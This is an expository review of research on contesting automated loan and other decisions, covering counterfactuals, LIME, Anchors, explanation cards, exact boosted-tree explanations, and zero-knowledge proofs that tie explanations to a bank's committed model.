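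Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two things an applicant might want. *Recourse* takes the refusal as correct and tells the applicant what to change, such as raising the balance to $14,000. *Contestability* starts from the suspicion that the refusal was wrong and gives the applicant evidence to challenge it. They rank possible errors by how strongly each one supports a challenge:

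| Level | The error in the loan case | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank refused someone who would have repaid | Facts the model didn't consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The applicant's true inputs justify a loan under the bank's own risk limit | Wrong input values, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The bank's decision is wrong for somebody similar | Counterfactuals and Anchors |
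| Somewhere inaccuracy | The predicted chance of repayment is wrong for somebody similar | LIME |

Counterfactual explanations can conflict with the belief that similar people deserve the same decision. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that $500 more in the account would have got the loan approved. The applicant replies that $500 makes no difference to anyone's ability to repay. If the applicant is right, either the refusal is wrong or approving someone with $500 more would be. Similar people can also deserve different decisions. A bank may lend to an 18-year-old and refuse a 17-year-old, who can't legally sign the contract.

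**LIME** may give an input such as income a negative coefficient when the applicant believes that more of it should help. The applicant may suspect an error in the model, but a bad fit could also have produced the minus sign. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the model must be wrong somewhere nearby if the average squared error of LIME's line is smaller than the variance of that input's contribution. Suppose the coefficient is −0.1 and the neighbours' incomes have a standard deviation of 0.2. The contribution then has a standard deviation of 0.02, so LIME's typical error must be below two percentage points. A proof of faithfulness could establish this, but it would show only that some probability nearby is wrong, which may not change any decision.

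**Anchors** can conflict with an applicant's belief that some fact is reason enough for a loan. Suppose an applicant believes that any income above $60,000 is enough, but according to the anchor, the bank refuses 98% of similar people with a balance under $5,000. If more than 2% of those people have incomes above $60,000, the bank must have wrongly refused some of them by the applicant's standard, though not necessarily this applicant.

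In each case, Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the applicant's belief is correct, but people's rules of thumb are often wrong. Proving that the bank computed the explanation correctly doesn't raise the explanation to a higher level, but it does rule out that the strange result came from another model.

### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

**Conflicting models.** Freiesleben and colleagues propose that a company train many models in the same way, varying only choices that the data don't settle, such as the random seed. Suppose 70 of 100 such models would reject a loan applicant and 30 would approve the loan. Either the 70 or the 30 are wrong, so a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of making the wrong decision.

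The bank could prove this split without revealing any of the models. It would commit to all 100, prove once that it trained them as planned, and then prove 100 decisions for each applicant who asks. At the speed Scaramuzza and colleagues measured for small models, proving the 100 decisions would take 40 to 70 seconds. But the split depends on which models the bank includes, so somebody else should approve the plan. A 70–30 split is a good reason for an employee to review the refusal, but it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong.

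**Wrong inputs** are the easiest of the three to handle with a proof. If the bank recorded a balance of $400 and the applicant had $14,000, the bank could prove that its model rejects the application with the first balance and approves it with the second. The bank can hardly object that its model is unreliable, since it relies on the same model for everyone else. The applicant first needs to see what the bank recorded, and still has to prove the true balance with a bank statement.

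**Facts outside the model** are the hardest to handle. An applicant may have a signed job offer that the model has no input for. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a company uses information as well as possible, extra information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. This is a good argument for letting applicants submit extra information. But the model never processes the job offer, so cryptography can't show what the offer should have changed, and a person has to decide.

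Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law may already entitle people to all of this evidence. They acknowledge that providing it could be costly for companies and expose confidential information. Proofs would reduce the exposure but not the cost.

### Letting the applicant ask the questions

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard. They count evidence as useful for contesting a decision if it is enough to trigger a review, even if it doesn't overturn the decision. By this standard, a model's error on a case similar to the customer's might be enough to make the bank review its decision, although most models make some errors on cases similar to almost any customer's.

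Counterfactuals can do more when the complaint is about discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out. A rejected job applicant might learn that they would have got an interview if they had been white. Huang and Grote think this alone may be enough to demand a new decision, even if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have worked.

An explanation can also help someone identify relevant facts that are missing from the model. In one of their examples, a model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that the prediction would change if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. He can tell from the counterfactual that his diagnosis is worth mentioning.

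The company has little reason to volunteer the most useful counterfactual, and a proof that its chosen one is true doesn't solve this problem. Huang and Grote therefore want applicants to be able to ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access. The company could attach a proof to each answer so that the applicant knows it came from the committed model. For a small model, this would take less than a second per answer.

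A few questions may not be enough to find discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations of changes to test. Unlimited questions would let people copy the model, so the limit has to balance secrecy against the chance of finding discrimination.

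Applicants may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and lost out on service jobs after doing badly on personality tests. He may not have realised that his condition was relevant to the tests. He also needed old job reports to show that it hadn't affected his work. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers with legal and statistical knowledge help people choose their questions. They leave open how much this help should cost.

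### Explanation cards

A single counterfactual can also mislead applicants who want recourse. Günther and colleagues imagine that the applicant with $4,000 in the account responds to the bank's advice by earning $55,000 and saving $5,000 a year. After two years the balance is $14,000 and the applicant expects a loan. But the applicant has assumed that a higher income does no harm and that being two years older makes no difference. Either assumption might be false for a complicated model, even though the original counterfactual was true.

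An *explanation card* states which conclusions are safe. Günther and colleagues give an example from a decision tree trained on German credit data. The applicant has no savings, and the card advises opening a savings account with 100 marks. It adds that:

- the advice remains valid with more than 100 marks, but only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account
- housing and other loans make no difference
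- a new job or another dependant could change the decision.

An applicant would find it hard to guess that opening a checking account could lead to the loan being refused. Günther and colleagues prove that we can't reliably learn anything about a model of unlimited complexity from a counterfactual unless the counterfactual comes with a region in which it remains valid. The region could still be tiny, but the card would show how small it is.

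They also designed a SHAP card for doctors. In one example, the SHAP values for age rise as patients get older, but the predicted risk of heart disease for one of these patients would fall with age. This can happen because ageing also changes the SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise. The card shows how much the prediction could change, so the doctor can see when the SHAP plot is unreliable.

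A company could also make false claims on a card, but some kinds of claim are easy to prove. Suppose the bank's card states that an applicant of any age will get a loan with an income of at least $50,000 and a balance of at least $14,000. The bank's score never falls when income or balance rises, and age has no effect, so the lowest score among these applicants is 78, at exactly $50,000 and $14,000. The bank would need to prove that it approves an applicant with those amounts, that the weights for income and balance aren't negative, and that the weight for age is zero.

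For a complicated model, the bank could instead prove that it would approve 1,000 random people from the region. The applicant could then be 95% confident that the bank would refuse at most 0.3% of people there. This is more useful than a single approved point, though it isn't a guarantee.

### Exact explanations of tree models

Some models can be explained without approximation. Luzio (2026), in *Leaf Values as Coordinates*, studies boosted trees, which add up one number from each of many decision trees. To explain a refusal, Luzio compares the applicant with someone the model accepted. Trees that give both people the same number cancel out. Luzio assigns each remaining difference to the input where the two people's paths through the tree first separate, then adds up the differences for each input.

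In one example, a home-equity applicant has a predicted probability of 0.151 and needs 0.50, while the accepted person has 0.733. The model adds in units called log-odds, then converts the total into a probability.

| Input | Applicant | Accepted person | Share of the gap | Effect of changing this alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolving debt burden | 81 | 0 | 2.260 | 1.110 |
| Average age of accounts, months | 38 | 74 | 0.182 | 0.291 |
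| Age of oldest account, months | 85 | 160 | 0.197 | 0.081 |
| Instalment loans with a balance | 1 | 2 | 0.050 | 0.029 |
| Instalment debt burden | Missing | 84 | 0.045 | 0.013 |
| Total | | | 2.734 | |

Luzio tested such tables on 2,060 queries. A checker who received only the table recovered the gap between the two people's scores to within 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is ordinary computer rounding error, but did not recover the applicant's own score.

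This shows that the method is exact, but it wouldn't expose a dishonest bank. If the bank swapped 2.260 and 0.182, the total would be the same. The bank could also invent the whole table or take it from a model it doesn't use. Luzio is right that a compliance reviewer could check the arithmetic without the model, but the reviewer would still need evidence that the numbers came from the model used to refuse the loan.

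A zero-knowledge proof could supply that evidence, probably with much less computation than LIME needs. The bank would only have to prove two people's paths through the committed trees and add up the differences. It could use the same commitment for a proof of training like the one by Melissaris and colleagues.

The bank could still choose which accepted person the table uses. Following the table worked almost as often when Luzio picked an arbitrary accepted person (at least 96.5% of the time) as when the person was carefully selected (96.7%). The bank could therefore try many people and send the table it likes best, and every table would be exact. To prevent this, the proof would have to include a fixed rule for choosing the person from a committed list. The table also reveals another customer's data, so the bank might need to use an invented person instead.

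An exact table is also easy to misread. The last column shows that paying off all revolving debt would add only 1.110 and raise the probability to about 0.35, so the bank would refuse again. The applicant might think it would add 2.260, raise the probability to about 0.63 and secure the loan. The difference between 2.260 and 1.110 depends on changing several inputs together.

Some changes are impossible, such as making an account three years older by next week. When Luzio allowed only feasible changes, the method's advice led to approval in 57% of cases across three datasets, a result Luzio says "nobody should deploy". Luzio's method held up better than the others, partly because its advice usually changes more inputs, so more changes remain after the impossible ones are removed.

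### Who checks the proof for the customer?

Few applicants would run a cryptographic check themselves. A phone app could do it in a fraction of a second, but if the bank supplies the app, the applicant must still trust the bank, so a consumer organisation or regulator would be a better supplier. The app should ask the applicant to confirm the recorded inputs and save a dated copy of the proof for a later complaint. A case worker could use the same software for applicants who can't do this themselves.

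Most adults should be able to follow an explanation like "you would have got the loan with $14,000". Huang and Grote cite psychological research showing that children learn, between the ages of five and twelve, to reason about how the past could have gone differently. According to Günther and colleagues, a 2024 study by VanNostrand and colleagues found that counterfactuals are easier to understand when they cover a region instead of a single point. But people can understand an explanation and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether their cards prevent misreadings, and Luzio acknowledges that no study has shown that exact tables help compliance officers.

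None of these papers tests how applicants would interpret a message saying that a proof is valid. A green tick next to a refusal could easily make an applicant think the refusal itself was right, and discourage a justified complaint. The app might say, "These reasons come from the model the bank registered. We have not checked whether the decision was fair or correct." It could then show the recorded balance and ask the applicant whether it is right.
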